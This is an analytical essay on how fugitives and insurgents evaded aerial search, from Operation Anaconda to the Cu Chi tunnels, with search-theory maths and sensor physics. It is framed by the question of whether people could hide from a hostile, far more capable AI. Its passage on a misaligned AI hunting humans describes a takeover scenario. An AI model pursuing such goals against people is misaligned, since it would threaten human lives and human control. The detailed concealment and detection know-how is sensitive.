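# How insurgents and fugitives escaped aerial surveillance, and whether people could hide from a far more capable AI

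## Hiders, searchers and the claim drawn from them

Armed groups and wanted men have often stayed hidden, sometimes for years, from armies and police forces that searched for them with aircraft, drones and satellites. One well-documented example is Operation Anaconda, a battle in March 2002 in the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan, where American forces fought al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before sending in infantry, American commanders searched a battlefield of ten kilometres by ten with every surveillance system available. The United States by then had drones, radar aircraft, satellites, heat-sensing cameras and sensitive equipment for intercepting radio traffic. Yet Biddle (2002), in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, found that the search revealed fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions the Americans eventually identified. Most of the fire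 that American troops received came from positions nobody had spotted.

Biddle, a researcher at the US Army War College, attributed this mainly to the terrain. Rock overhangs hid men from above, and small groups in the robes of local herdsmen looked like herdsmen from a distance. His figure rests on interviews with officers who fought in the battle, and it counts only positions that were eventually found, so the sensors may have revealed an even smaller share. He was also writing for an army with an interest in showing that wars still need infantry, which is a reason for some care with his wider argument and, to a lesser extent, with the count.

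The hidden men did not win, however. American soldiers found most of the positions by advancing on ground that al-Qaeda wanted to keep, which forced the defenders to shoot and reveal where they were. Someone who only wants to stay hidden has no ground to defend, so he does not give himself away like that.

Many of the longest searches of this kind have been part of counterinsurgency, a government's or army's campaign against an armed movement that hides among a population or in rough country. These campaigns usually include political and economic measures as well as fighting, because both sides want the support of the same people. Other searches have been for a single fugitive. In both cases, the hider is the person or group trying not to be found, and the searcher is the force trying to find them.

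Overhead search means looking for people from aircraft, drones or satellites, with cameras, heat sensors or radar. Searchers have seldom relied on it alone. They also use signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted radio, telephone or other electronic traffic, and human intelligence, which is information from people such as informers, prisoners, defectors, witnesses and members of the public. According to ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, a guide from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, people who work openly, such as debriefers and military attachés, collect most human intelligence, although most readers associate it with spies. It is also the oldest method, and it was the main one until the technical advances of the middle and later twentieth century.

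Hunting one person differs from hunting a military unit. *Manhunting* (Marks, Meer and Nilson, 2005), a thesis by three American officers, argued that their own forces kept confusing the two. An enemy unit may hide for a while, but it must eventually attack to win, which makes it visible. A fugitive never has to attack, but he usually needs a support network of people who bring him food, news, transport or shelter. The officers thought a searcher might have to identify this network before finding the man. They warned that this is hard, because the ties may go back decades and show no recent sign that an outsider could notice.

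### The steps of a search

The US Air Force divides an attack on a target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which it calls the kill chain. The sequence starts with the searcher already looking at roughly the right part of the world, which is often the hardest part to achieve when the target is one person. A search for someone in hiding must complete five steps.

1. Look in the right area. An aircraft covers only the ground that its crew or controllers choose. In July 2000 Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted David Deptula, an American general who had recently commanded air patrols over northern Iraq, as saying that the Air Force generally aimed its sensors where other intelligence had already directed it. So a tip from an informer or an intercepted call may decide this step before any camera is switched on.
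2. Detect something. The hider has to differ from the surroundings in some way that the sensor can register, such as shape, warmth, movement or the way a surface reflects radar. Under a rock overhang there may be no such difference to register.
3. Recognise it as the target. A detection that turns out to be an animal, a bystander, a warm rock or some other harmless thing is a false alarm, and somebody has to spend time ruling it out. The herdsmen of the Shah-i-Kot caused trouble at this step; cameras could see them perfectly well.
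4. Fix its position. Analysts compare the new picture with older ones that contain landmarks of known location, or they use satellite navigation, until they have a position good enough to send a patrol or a weapon to.
5. Act before it moves. During the Kosovo war of 1999 American forces could sometimes photograph a new target, have analysts in California examine the picture, take a decision in Italy and pass the details to an aircraft near the target in as little as twelve minutes. Often they were much slower.

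A failure at any step spoils the whole attempt. According to *Winning the Kill Chain Competition* (Penney, 2023), if the searcher finds a target and then loses sight of it, the chain breaks and the process goes back to an earlier step. This favors the hider, who needs to defeat only one of the five steps. The searcher has an advantage too, which stories of famous escapes tend to leave out. It can start again as often as its time and money allow, and the hider has to defeat a step every time.

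A search can get the first step right and still fail. In 2003 a Philippine army brigade, supported by American intelligence, hunted the militant leader Khadaffy Janjalani for five months without catching him, although he was moving about in a zone of only ten kilometres by six. The planners blamed intelligence that reached them too late, which would be a failure at the fifth step. Marks and colleagues, one of whom had been a liaison officer with the brigade, disagreed. They thought the planners had treated Janjalani as an enemy unit and had never worked out how a fugitive decides where to go next. If so, getting pictures sooner would have helped less than the planners believed.

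### The searcher's tools

*From Balloons to Blackbirds* (Brugioni, 1993) traces the history of overhead reconnaissance from the American Civil War to the satellite. Aeroplanes came into use for this in 1911, when Italy sent some to Libya to bomb, scout and photograph Turkish troops. Aerial photography became routine in the First World War. By 1918 the British army photographed the whole enemy trench system at least once every ten days, from a standard height of 6,600 feet, according to a wartime manual described in Smithsonian magazine's *Portrait of the Enemy*. The manual was needed because the photographs were harder to interpret than to take. From above, a circle could be a haystack or a gun emplacement, and untrained people could not tell which. James Barnes, an American officer who helped prepare the manual, later wrote of a battle between the camera and camouflage, so the hiders were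 adapting from the beginning.

Ordinary cameras need daylight and clear air. Radar, which sends out radio waves and measures their reflections, needs neither. During the Second World War, bombers carried radar sets that drew a rough map of the ground through cloud. By the Vietnam War, American aircraft also had infrared sensors, which register heat and can pick out a person, an engine or a cooking fire at night. Radar for tracking vehicles later improved a great deal. In 2000, the American Joint STARS aircraft could detect moving and stationary targets over an area as large as southern Iraq.

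Satellites let searchers observe countries they could not safely fly over. The United States recovered its first film from a photographic satellite in 1960, and by 2000 its Lacrosse satellites were making detailed radar images through cloud. But a satellite in low orbit passes over any one place in minutes, leaving a gap in coverage until it returns.

Drones filled some of those gaps because they can stay overhead. According to TIME, Israeli engineers in the 1980s built drones with video cameras that could monitor a person of interest for hours at a time. The United States adopted similar drones, and during the Gulf War of 1991 one of its Pioneers filmed Iraqi soldiers surrendering to it. A larger American drone, the Predator, followed, and from the autumn of 2001 Predators carried missiles over Afghanistan. The crew watching a person could now also attack him, so the fifth step no longer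 had to wait for another aircraft.

The newest tool is software that analyzes the images, because drones and satellites produce far more pictures than people can look at. In 2000 General Michael Ryan, then head of the US Air Force, looked forward to software that would merge pictures from many kinds of sensor so that "things just leap out at you". In 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to have computer programs pick out objects in drone video. Progress was slower than Ryan hoped. In July 2023, Penney still listed the automatic identification of targets among the functions the Air Force ought to automate. AI has improved a lot since then, so her list is a poor guide to what such software can do now.

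Confidence in these tools has exceeded results before. In October 1996 Ryan's predecessor, Ronald Fogleman, forecast that in the first quarter of the twenty-first century it would become possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". By July 2000 Ryan was saying that this had in a sense already come true, because the United States could find anything of significance in one area if it concentrated all its sensors there. Anaconda, twenty months later, came close to testing that claim directly, and the claim failed. Part of the reason is that Fogleman's forecast was about moving things, and opponents of the United States had learned from its earlier wars to keep still or show themselves only briefly. During the Kosovo war, for example, Serb tanks hid under trees when they were not in action, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain*.

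### The claim

Cases like these bear on an argument about artificial intelligence. The argument is that determined people have repeatedly evaded overhead search, even by rich, well-equipped states that very much wanted to find them, so some people would escape even a hostile AI far more capable than any past searcher.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, described a similar claim in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out, and tested it against several kinds of catastrophe. Their argument was about numbers and distance, whereas the narrower claim about hiders also requires that people can stay out of reach of a capable enemy that is actively looking for them.

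The hostile AI in the claim is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 uses the word in much the same way. As quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it says that misaligned systems "have goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". How likely such a system is, and whether it would want to hunt people, are separate questions from whether it could find them.

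Human extinction means that no human being is left alive. People who talk about AI "doom" do not all mean this. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hidden survivors matter only to the literal meaning, because civilisation could collapse and humanity could lose control for good even if a few thousand people were still living in caves.

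The history of hiding would support the claim if hiders had typically escaped because of physical obstacles that any searcher would face, such as solid rock overhead or a landscape with too many harmless warm objects to check in time. The support would be stronger if some of them had hidden without help and come out when they chose to. Hiding for seven years is impressive when the searcher is a government that will lose interest, but much less so when the searcher can continue for seventy.

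The claim would be weaker if hiders had survived mostly because of the searcher's own limits. Governments run short of aircraft and analysts, respect borders at least sometimes, and hold back from killing everyone in a village to reach one man. An AI might have none of these limits. The claim would also be weaker if most hunts had ended because somebody talked or the hider made a mistake, since people would go on doing both. There is some reason to expect this. In a review of Benjamin Runkle's book *Wanted Dead or Alive*, Polin reports that the United States captured or killed its man in six of the eight large manhunts Runkle studied, and that local informants mattered more than either terrain or technology. Eight cases are few, and the United States was the searcher in all of them.

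The choice of cases is a problem for both sides of the argument. Historians and journalists write about long, dramatic hunts, and rarely about fugitives whom the police catch on the first afternoon. This selection effect makes hiding look easier than it was. A smaller one makes hiding look harder, because the people who hid best may never have come to anyone's notice.

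## How a search from the air finds a person, and how it misses

Searches from the air miss people under cover like the rock overhangs of the Shah-i-Kot valley mostly because of physical limits on what sensors can detect. Most other misses are a matter of probability, as when fighters in the valley passed for herdsmen, or when a hider is visible now and then but never while an aircraft is passing. Rough numbers for all of these help separate the misses that more aircraft or better software would have prevented from those that neither would have.

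### What each sensor registers

An ordinary camera records sunlight reflected from the ground and whatever is on it. A person stands out if his colour or brightness differs from the background, if he casts a shadow, or if he moves. Leaves, roofs and smoke block the view.

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three standard detection programs on clear daylight pictures of people in open country, then degraded the test pictures to imitate disasters. On one of their two sets of pictures, heavy rain reduced the programs' detections by at most 11%. When the light was cut to about a twentieth, roughly a dim dusk, the programs found no one in either set. In 300 real night photographs from drones, the software found two of the 759 people shown. Training on moderately dark pictures helped the programs find some people at the simulated dusk, but almost none in the real night photographs.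 This is a limit of ordinary cameras more than of searching at night, because a searcher with a heat sensor would not depend on such pictures.

A person who keeps still in dull clothing can be hard for software to find from the air, even in daylight. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested software that picks out the 16 most likely spots in each frame of drone video for a closer look. With the drone 117 metres up, the best version included a walking person among its 16 spots in 92% of samples. When a person in earth tones kept still, the figure was between 0 and 7.5% at every height from 60 metres up. A bright vest raised it to 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60. However, the walker wore red on pale gravel, and the still person was partly under trees in some clips. Clothing, posture, cover and height all changed together, at one site over two afternoons,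 so the results don't show how much of the gap came from stillness alone.

Heat cameras work mostly at infrared wavelengths of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The infrared scanners on American aircraft in Vietnam could already register temperature differences of 0.1 to 0.3 degrees, according to *Analysis of Tactical Intelligence Experience in Southeast Asia* (Johnson, Joyce and colleagues, 1974), a review for the US Defense Department. But the review found them of limited use to ground troops, mainly because crews could not read the images in flight. Leaves, canvas, glass and rock also absorb the infrared from a body behind them, so the camera records the temperature of the leaf or the rock instead. Warm ground is a problem too, because a person on a sun-heated slope may be no warmer than the stones.

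Leaves hide people less completely than rock because a canopy has gaps. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, found that single heat images from 35 metres above dense forest showed only fragments of the people lying below. When they combined many images taken from different points along the flight path, the leaves blurred away and the fragments added up to a human shape. In a later series of 17 field experiments, which Venkat and Anjali summarise, the group's drone found 38 of 42 hidden people and raised one false alarm. This is the best result for people under trees, but the drone flew at only about one metre a second, walking pace or slower, and needed eight flights to cover six hectares. At that rate a forest of 400 square kilometres would take more than 50,000 flights, and the people below would have to keep still while the drone collected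 its images.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but its ability to see through leaves depends on the wavelength. Waves a few centimetres long mostly scatter off foliage, and longer ones pass through. NISAR, a satellite that NASA and the Indian space agency launched in 2025, uses a wavelength of 25 centimetres, which penetrates forest canopies, and images the same places twice every 12 days, according to NASA's *NISAR L-Band Data Released, Expanding Record of Surface Changes* (2026). The European satellite Biomass uses 70 centimetres, which Spatial Source's *Biomass’ first year of mapping Earth’s vegetation* (2026) describes as better for measuring trunks and branches. The trunks also make a person hard to find, because his small echo is mixed in with thousands of theirs.

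Radar can detect people through vegetation when they move. In 1968 and 1969 American forces in Vietnam tried out ground radars for this purpose at 430 megahertz, a wavelength of about 70 centimetres. An echo from something moving comes back at a slightly different frequency, and the radars picked out that shift. Branches also move in the wind, so the engineers had to add processing to cancel the swaying foliage. A man sitting against a tree produces hardly any shift. A few metres of rock or earth between the sensor and the person is generally enough to block light, heat and radar.

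### How much detail a sensor can show

Light passing through an opening spreads slightly, and this blurs even a perfect camera. The smallest detail that a camera can separate on the ground is about

detail = 1.22 × wavelength × height ÷ mirror width

In visible light with a wavelength of half a thousandth of a millimetre, a satellite at 500 kilometres with a mirror 2.4 metres wide, the size of the Hubble Space Telescope's, can at best resolve details of about 13 centimetres. A standing person seen from directly above is perhaps 50 centimetres across the shoulders, about four times that size. That is enough to show that someone is there, especially with a long shadow, but far from enough to tell who. Resolving details of one centimetre would need a mirror 30 metres wide, and turbulence in the air would blur the picture anyway.

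The same formula explains why heat searches for people use aircraft. Infrared light has a wavelength about twenty times longer than visible light, so the same satellite could only distinguish heat details about 2.5 metres across or larger, and a person's warmth would blend into the surrounding ground. A low drone with a small lens can detect much finer detail because it is a hundred or more times closer to the ground.

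For radar, the formula gives absurdly coarse results. NISAR's antenna reflector is 12 metres wide and the satellite orbits at 747 kilometres, so its 25-centimetre waves could not separate objects less than about 19 kilometres apart. Engineers avoid this by combining the echoes that the satellite receives as it moves along, as if they came from one huge antenna. Circuit Digest's *US-India NISAR Satellite Radar Reveals a 'Hummingbird' Etched in Antarctic Ice* puts the length of an equivalent single antenna at about 65,000 feet, or 20 kilometres. The radar resolves objects down to about five metres, according to *NASA-ISRO Satellite Sends First Radar Images of Earth's Surface* (2025), published by JPL, the NASA laboratory that built it. That is fine enough for mapping forests and ice, but radars on aircraft can resolve smaller objects, so five metres is not a physical limit.

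A camera that flies lower or zooms in sees each person in more detail but covers less ground. Processing the images involves a similar trade-off. When Venkat and Anjali shrank each high-definition frame to fit their detector, the walker at 117 metres was in the picture but was among the detector's 16 spots in 1.8% of samples. When they cut the frame into 24 full-resolution pieces and examined each one, the figure rose to 92%.

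### Koopman's formula

Search planners still use mathematics from the Second World War. The theory began in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), and the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out most of it while looking for better ways to find submarines. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives a derivation using little more than multiplication.

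Suppose a hider sits still somewhere in an area A, and every spot in it is equally likely. An aircraft flies a total distance L while its sensor covers a strip of width w, so it sweeps an area wL. The coverage, C, is wL ÷ A. Now cut the flight into n equal pieces and suppose that they lie at random with respect to one another. The strip under any one piece contains the hider with probability C ÷ n. If it does, the sensor reveals him with some probability g, the chance per look. So one piece finds him with probability gC ÷ n and fails with probability 1 − gC ÷ n. The whole flight fails only if every piece fails, which has probability (1 − gC ÷ n) multiplied by itself n times. As n grows, this approaches e^(−gC), where e is about 2.718. The chance of finding a hider who is in the area is therefore

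P = 1 − e^(−gC)

The Coast Guard's version gives the same result without a separate g, because its planners reduce the width of the strip to allow for targets the sensor misses.

The hider may not be in the search area, so the chance of finding him is P multiplied by the probability that he is there. If that probability is 60%, more flying over that area cannot raise the chance of success above 60%. Australian police had this problem when they concentrated their hunt for the fugitive Dezi Freeman on the wrong district.

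An aircraft that searches a strip half a kilometre wide at 100 kilometres an hour sweeps 50 square kilometres an hour. If the search area is 400 square kilometres, it reaches a coverage of 1 in eight hours. If the hider is in the open and every pass over him reveals him (g = 1), the search has a 63% chance of finding him. It has a 37% chance of missing him because the aircraft flies at random, sweeping some ground more than once and some not at all. If only one pass in twenty reveals him (g = 0.05), the same eight hours give about a 5% chance of finding him.

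| Flying time | Coverage | Hider in the open | Hider visible on 5% of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 63% | 5% |
| 24 hours | 3 | 95% | 14% |
| 80 hours | 10 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 480 hours | 60 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A 95% chance of finding the better hider takes twenty times as long, about 480 hours. That is twenty days of continuous flying for one aircraft, or one day for twenty aircraft. A government with one spare aircraft might well give up, and the hider would then have escaped at least as much because of the government's budget as because of his hiding place.

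For a well-hidden person the random formula is probably close, even though few crews fly at random. At a coverage of 1, it gives a 63% chance of finding the person. Perfect parallel lines would find everyone with a perfect sensor, and would give 79% under a standard model of human eyesight. The U.S. Coast Guard treats the random figure as the least one should expect of an organised search, but navigation errors, weather, moving targets and weak sensors push real searches toward it. For the same effective effort, a sensor that detects only a quarter of what it passes over gets 68% even from perfect parallel lines.

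The weak point is the value of g. At sea, planners have used measured values since the 1950s. On land, *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003) found that nobody appeared to have made a comprehensive attempt to apply the theory, and called for experiments to measure how well searchers detect people in different terrain. Some experiments have since been done, including one in which an autonomous drone looked for volunteers playing lost hikers in rocky Mediterranean country. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues, 2025) reported that the detection model agreed well with what the drone found. A man who does not want to be found will have a lower g, and often nobody has measured it.

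### When more passes stop helping

Under the formula, any g above zero makes detection nearly certain after enough looks, if each look is an independent chance. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the example of two searches with detection chances of 60% and 70%. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, so together they succeed 88% of the time. *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* (Forrest, 1975), a text for American naval officers, states the rule more carefully. The calculation should use each look's chance of detection given that all the earlier looks have failed. Earlier failures may be evidence that the hider is somewhere the sensor cannot reach.

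A 5% chance of finding a hider on each pass can describe two different situations. Every hider may leave cover for about an hour a day, so that each pass has roughly a one in twenty chance of catching him outside. Or one hider in twenty may lie in the open all the time while the other nineteen stay under solid rock. After 480 hours, the searcher has a 95% chance of finding any given hider in the first situation but still only 5% in the second, because the early passes find the one in the open and later passes can't find the rest.

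Most real cases probably lie in between. If half of a group never comes out from under rock and each of the others is visible on a tenth of passes, the average chance of detection per pass is again 5%, but the chance of ever finding a randomly chosen member rises only toward 50%. Passes may also keep missing people for less permanent reasons, such as a route that always crosses the valley at noon, when the rocks are hottest, or always from the side where the cliff overhangs. Changing the sensor, hour or angle may then help more than ten further passes of the same kind. Venkat and Anjali's figure of up to 7.5% for a still person comes from many samples of the same person in the same few places, so it does not follow that twenty passes would probably have found him.

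*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves that, for a target that stays put, the true chance of detection under the best search plan approaches one as search time goes to infinity. No such result can hold if the target is somewhere the sensor has no chance of detecting it, or somewhere the searcher ruled out from the start.

"Subjective" in the title refers to the probability that the planner calculates, which can differ from the true one. Planners cannot tell when a search has missed someone because, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, a frame with no detections looks the same whether the ground is empty or the software cannot detect the people on it. Suppose planners give an area a 60% chance of containing the hider, search it with what they believe is a 75% chance of detection, and find nothing. Their calculation lowers the 60% to about 27%,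 so they send the aircraft elsewhere. But if the man is under an overhang, the true chance of detection was zero, so the 60% should not have changed and they have moved the search away from him.

### False alarms

So far a detection has meant finding the right person. Forrest noted that search theory often ignores false alarms, in effect assuming they take up little of the searcher's time. That may be reasonable when searching for submarines in an empty ocean, but it is badly wrong in country with plenty of wildlife.

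Suppose a heat camera passes over one person and 2,000 large animals, and its software labels 90% of people and 2% of animals as people. It would flag about 40 animals and, most of the time, the person. Although the software mislabels few of the animals, only about one alarm in 41 would be real, because there are so many more animals than people.

Longer searches make this worse. Over the 480 hours needed to catch the careful hider, the aircraft passes over every animal about 60 times. If the animals stay in the open and the errors are random, the software raises around 2,400 false alarms. The hider, visible on one pass in twenty, sets off about three alarms. Analysts then have to check about 800 false alarms for each real one, unless they can recognise the animals they have already dismissed.

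Field results are no better than the invented numbers. Venkat and Anjali cite pictures from a police search, taken from about 300 metres above forest, in which fewer than 3.5% of the detections made by programs that look for unusual objects were correct. They also describe how Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy ran a detector over 18,759 frames of drone video after the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. On a standard test the detector had found 84% of people, and 79% of its detections had been correct. On the real video it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search party, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. Venkat and Anjali saw a milder version of this when they set their standard detector to a fixed rate of false alarms at one location and found that the rate was 1.7 to 3.4 times higher at new locations. A searcher can make the software stricter, but then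 it also misses more people.

False alarms matter less when searchers can check them quickly. In Vietnam, American helicopters carried "people sniffers", devices that detected the tiny airborne particles given off by fires and engines. According to Johnson and colleagues, most units got little from them because they broke down and had a high rate of false alarms. The exceptions included the Ninth Division, which got excellent results when it flew the sniffers with scout and armed helicopters that could investigate immediately. Photographs could not be checked as quickly. Interpreting them considerably strained the US Seventh Air Force, and the CIA also had too few photo interpreters.

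A second measurement can sometimes check the first. The International Ice Patrol, which warns ships of icebergs in the North Atlantic, used a radar that could not distinguish ships from icebergs. Its aircraft therefore flew overlapping sweeps, and the operators worked out each object's course and speed from the two sightings. For the 41 alarms in the example, suppose a second sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. Keeping only the alarms that both sensors raised would leave about one animal and, four times out of five, the person. But the chance of missing him on that pass would rise from 10% to 19%, and more false alarms would remain if both sensors mistook a boar asleep under a bush for a person. Software that mislabelled one animal in 2,000 instead of one in 50 would do about as well without the second sensor, and would still miss only one person in ten.

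## Hiding underground: Cu Chi and Gaza

A few metres of earth hide a person from the sensors that aircraft normally carry. Searchers must instead look for traces that people living underground leave at the surface, send people in on foot, or find someone who knows the way in. American and Australian forces tried all three methods in Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas who lived in and fought from tunnels in Cu Chi district, north-west of Saigon.

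### Life in the Cu Chi tunnels

The Viet Minh, the movement that fought French rule, dug the first tunnels in the 1940s, and the Viet Cong extended them from about 1960. The soil was good for tunnelling. According to the soil scientist Kenneth Olson, iron had washed out of the top metre and a half and collected in the layers below, where it cemented the clay. People dug in the monsoon, when the earth was soft. The walls dried almost as hard as concrete and stood without props.

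*The Tunnels of Cu Chi*, a lecture by Almodovar and Rogers that draws on the 1985 book of the same name by the journalists Tom Mangold and John Penycate, describes how the tunnels were dug. Two people took turns digging while two or three carried the earth away, at about a cubic metre per person per day. The passages were about a metre wide and between 0.8 and 1.8 metres high, under at least 1.5 metres of earth, and some complexes had four levels. Digging 200 kilometres of passage 1.3 metres high would mean removing 260,000 cubic metres of earth, which a thousand people could do in about nine months. A district that supported the guerrillas could therefore easily supply the labour. Hiding the earth was probably harder. The diggers put it under houses, into potato furrows and trench banks, and into streams.

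Published lengths for the network differ partly because some measure the distance it spanned and others the total length of passage. Olson's 250 kilometres is the distance over which the tunnels linked Viet Cong bases, from the Cambodian border to the edge of Saigon. In a later paper, quoted in Vietnam Veteran News' *Cu Chi Soil and Iron Triangle Soil Tunnels*, he put the same distance at 150 kilometres. HistoryNet gives more than 150 miles, or 240 kilometres, for the same stretch. Almodovar and Rogers put the total length of passage at about 200 kilometres, while the South China Morning Post's *The Tunnels of Cu Chi*, a review of Mangold and Penycate's book, puts it at about 320. Since 320 kilometres is 200 miles, somebody may have mixed up the units. The Australian veterans' department gives the largest figure in Anzac Portal's *Clearing Vietcong tunnels during the Vietnam War*, which says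 the system "covered some 400 km" north of Cu Chi village. That wording could refer to either measure.

Air, cooking and movement all left marks above ground. The ventilation shafts slanted to keep rain out and looked like termite mounds, according to *Cu Chi Tunnels* (2025), an article in the magazine All About History. Cooks used a stove designed in 1951 by Hoang Cam, a Viet Minh army cook. It led the smoke through long underground channels so that little of it rose in any one place. The entrances had trapdoors hidden under leaves, which someone changed every three days. Some entrances were in pigsties, which the Viet Cong expected American soldiers to search half-heartedly.

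The tunnels also depended on people at the surface. Cu Chi lay across the land and river routes that brought supplies from Cambodia, and many of its villagers supported the Viet Cong. When the Americans built a large base on top of part of the network, they hired local workers, many of whom passed on what they saw. According to Almodovar and Rogers, the Viet Cong consistently had a few hours' to a few days' warning of an attack.

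### Operation Crimp

In January 1966 about 8,000 American and Australian troops went into the Ho Bo Woods, near Cu Chi, to destroy the headquarters that directed Viet Cong operations around Saigon. They were looking in the right area. Informers, prisoners and aerial reconnaissance had all pointed to the same 31 square kilometres, and planners believed the headquarters had four guarded entrances. Hours before the assault, Major John Essex-Clarke, an Australian officer, flew over his battalion's landing zone and noticed that little grew there. He suspected defences nearby, so the commanders moved the landing. HistoryNet reports that the troops would otherwise have landed on a hidden enemy position.

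The searchers had missed the size of the network and its entrances. According to Anzac Portal, the troops even had "no idea the tunnels existed". That is hard to reconcile with the intelligence about a headquarters with guarded entrances, unless the planners expected a few bunkers and told the infantry little. The captured papers better show how much the intelligence had missed. According to *Operation CRIMP Nets Trove of Documents (14 JAN 1966)* (Stewart, 2024), an American sergeant, Sedgwick Tourison, plotted where each batch of documents had been found on a map that already showed what the army knew about the Viet Cong in the region, and concluded that the older information was completely obsolete.

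The preparations also warned the people below. They had seen the reconnaissance aircraft and knew that an offensive usually followed. After the bombers and artillery had finished, American battalions converged on the suspected site of the headquarters and found very little. The Australians, a few kilometres away, came under fire from trees, trenches and holes in the ground, and that night small groups of Viet Cong appeared inside their perimeter and vanished again. Their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Alex Preece, worked out that the enemy was underneath him. (In Anzac Portal's version the Australians reached that conclusion on the third day, after covering their whole area without seeing a single Viet Cong.)

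American soldiers found a way in on January 11, when Sergeant Stewart Green sat on a nail in a trapdoor. They blew smoke into the hole, and it rose through the woods from other entrances, revealing them. Spread evenly over the 31 square kilometres, the force would have had one soldier for every 3,900 square metres, about half a football pitch. Even with that many soldiers, it found the tunnels only with the help of gunfire, Green's accident and the smoke.

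Australian engineers then mapped the passages with telephone wire and compasses. HistoryNet credits them with more than ten miles of tunnel, but Anzac Portal puts the whole force's discoveries at nearly two kilometres. Even the larger figure is less than a tenth of Almodovar and Rogers' total. The American commander, Major General Jonathan Seaman, ended the operation after six days because he lacked the troops to explore the rest. The Australians had searched part of the tunnel that led to the headquarters, but learned only decades later how close they had come. Most of the Viet Cong fighters got away. The Americans and Australians lost 22 dead, and counted 128 Viet Cong killed, with perhaps 190 more.

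### Later searches, bombing and losses

A year later 30,000 American troops returned for Operation Cedar Falls. This time they moved the villagers out, stripped the vegetation and bulldozed the land to expose entrances. They also dragged trees behind armoured vehicles to leave a layer of fine dust, which showed the footprints of anyone who came up at night. With the villagers gone, a fresh path or a tended field would have looked suspicious. According to Almodovar and Rogers, the troops found half a million documents and another headquarters, but not the one they were after. The tunnels were also hard to destroy. In the dry season the clay withstood 40-pound charges, and explosives that did work usually wrecked only the top level, which the Viet Cong dug out again. When troops flooded the tunnels, the soil absorbed the water, and tear gas dispersed after about a week.

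American troops had more success against smaller hiding holes near Duc Pho, on the coast far to the north-east. In *Hole Huntin'*, an army brochure, Crosby (1968) writes that his battalion had been "walking right over" its enemy for weeks. In July 1967 it captured a wounded and frightened man who pointed to a small pile of leaves beside some bamboo. The leaves covered a wooden door about 45 centimetres square. By evening one of the battalion's companies had killed eight people and captured another within 250 metres. The soldiers soon learned to notice worn bamboo, faint trails, breathing pipes and food left cooking. Each company searched no more than one square kilometre at a time and had no deadline.

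Crosby's battalion reported killing 386 enemy fighters and capturing 77 in a month, while losing 12 of its own men. These are the unit's own figures, from a brochure meant to spread its method. The battalion took only 158 weapons from those 463 people, so many of them may have been unarmed. Still, its results changed strikingly after one prisoner taught it what to look for. When it searched again, it found holes it had been passing over.

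At Cu Chi, bombing ended the tunnels' usefulness. In 1969 and, by HistoryNet's account, into 1970, B-52s dropped delayed-fuse bombs that exploded deep in the ground. The crews did not need to know where anyone was, because they were destroying the ground across a whole area. Until then, according to the Kirkus review of *The Tunnels of Cu Chi*, the American military had tended to regard the tunnels as "little more than an annoyance", which may help explain why the bombing came so late.

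Of 300 Viet Cong defending the tunnels when Operation Crimp began, four survived the war, according to Anzac Portal, which also cites a Vietnamese estimate of 12,000 fighters and civilians killed in Cu Chi. Not all of the other 296 died while hiding. The Viet Cong also used the tunnels as a base for their attack on Saigon in the Tet Offensive of 1968, in which they suffered terrible losses. People who only wanted to survive could have stayed out of that attack, but they would still have faced the bombing.

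### Finding a tunnel through the ground

Aircraft fail to find tunnels because soil weakens every signal they rely on. Light stops at the surface. Much of a radar pulse bounces off the ground, and moist soil, especially clay, absorbs most of the rest within a short distance. Heat gets through, but slowly and faintly. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts. If the heat of ten people rose evenly through 200 square metres of ground, it would add five watts to each square metre, which might warm the surface by half a degree. Vietnam War infrared scanners could detect a difference that small, but shade and damp soil change the ground temperature by several degrees within the same area. An overhead picture is more likely to show dug-out soil, paths or a warm air shaft than the heat of the people below.

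Pringle, Ruffell and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Forensic geoscience non-invasive detection and characterisation of underground clandestine complexes* that ground surveys had been more successful than remote sensing at detecting buried structures. They advise investigators to use maps and overhead pictures to choose where to survey.

Ground-penetrating radar sends a radio pulse straight down from an instrument that someone moves across the surface. The pulse reflects where soil gives way to air, and the delay gives the depth:

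depth = speed in soil × delay ÷ 2

For *Unsupervised detection of underground tunnels in ground-penetrating radar using depth-restricted reconstruction scoring*, Junaid, Khan and Ahmed (2026) had three tunnels dug by hand near Islamabad. Radar pulses travelled through the soil there at 8.5 centimetres per nanosecond, so a pulse that took 28 nanoseconds to go down and back had reached a depth of about 1.2 metres. The researchers trained software on surveys of one site before the digging, so that it learned what undisturbed ground looked like there, and then had it flag anything unusual. It detected all 29 crossings of a tunnel whose roof was 0.9 to 1.4 metres down. The other two tunnels, with roofs at about 1.5 and 2 metres, left no clear trace in the radar images. They were slightly narrower, and one of them was in wet soil, so depth may not be the whole reason. But 1.5 metres was the minimum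 roof thickness at Cu Chi, and the soil there was clay, which usually absorbs more of a radar pulse than the loam at Islamabad.

Pringle and colleagues put the usual limit of ground radar at about ten metres, much deeper than it reached in Islamabad. Soil probably explains most of the difference, since radar reaches further in dry sand than in loam or clay.

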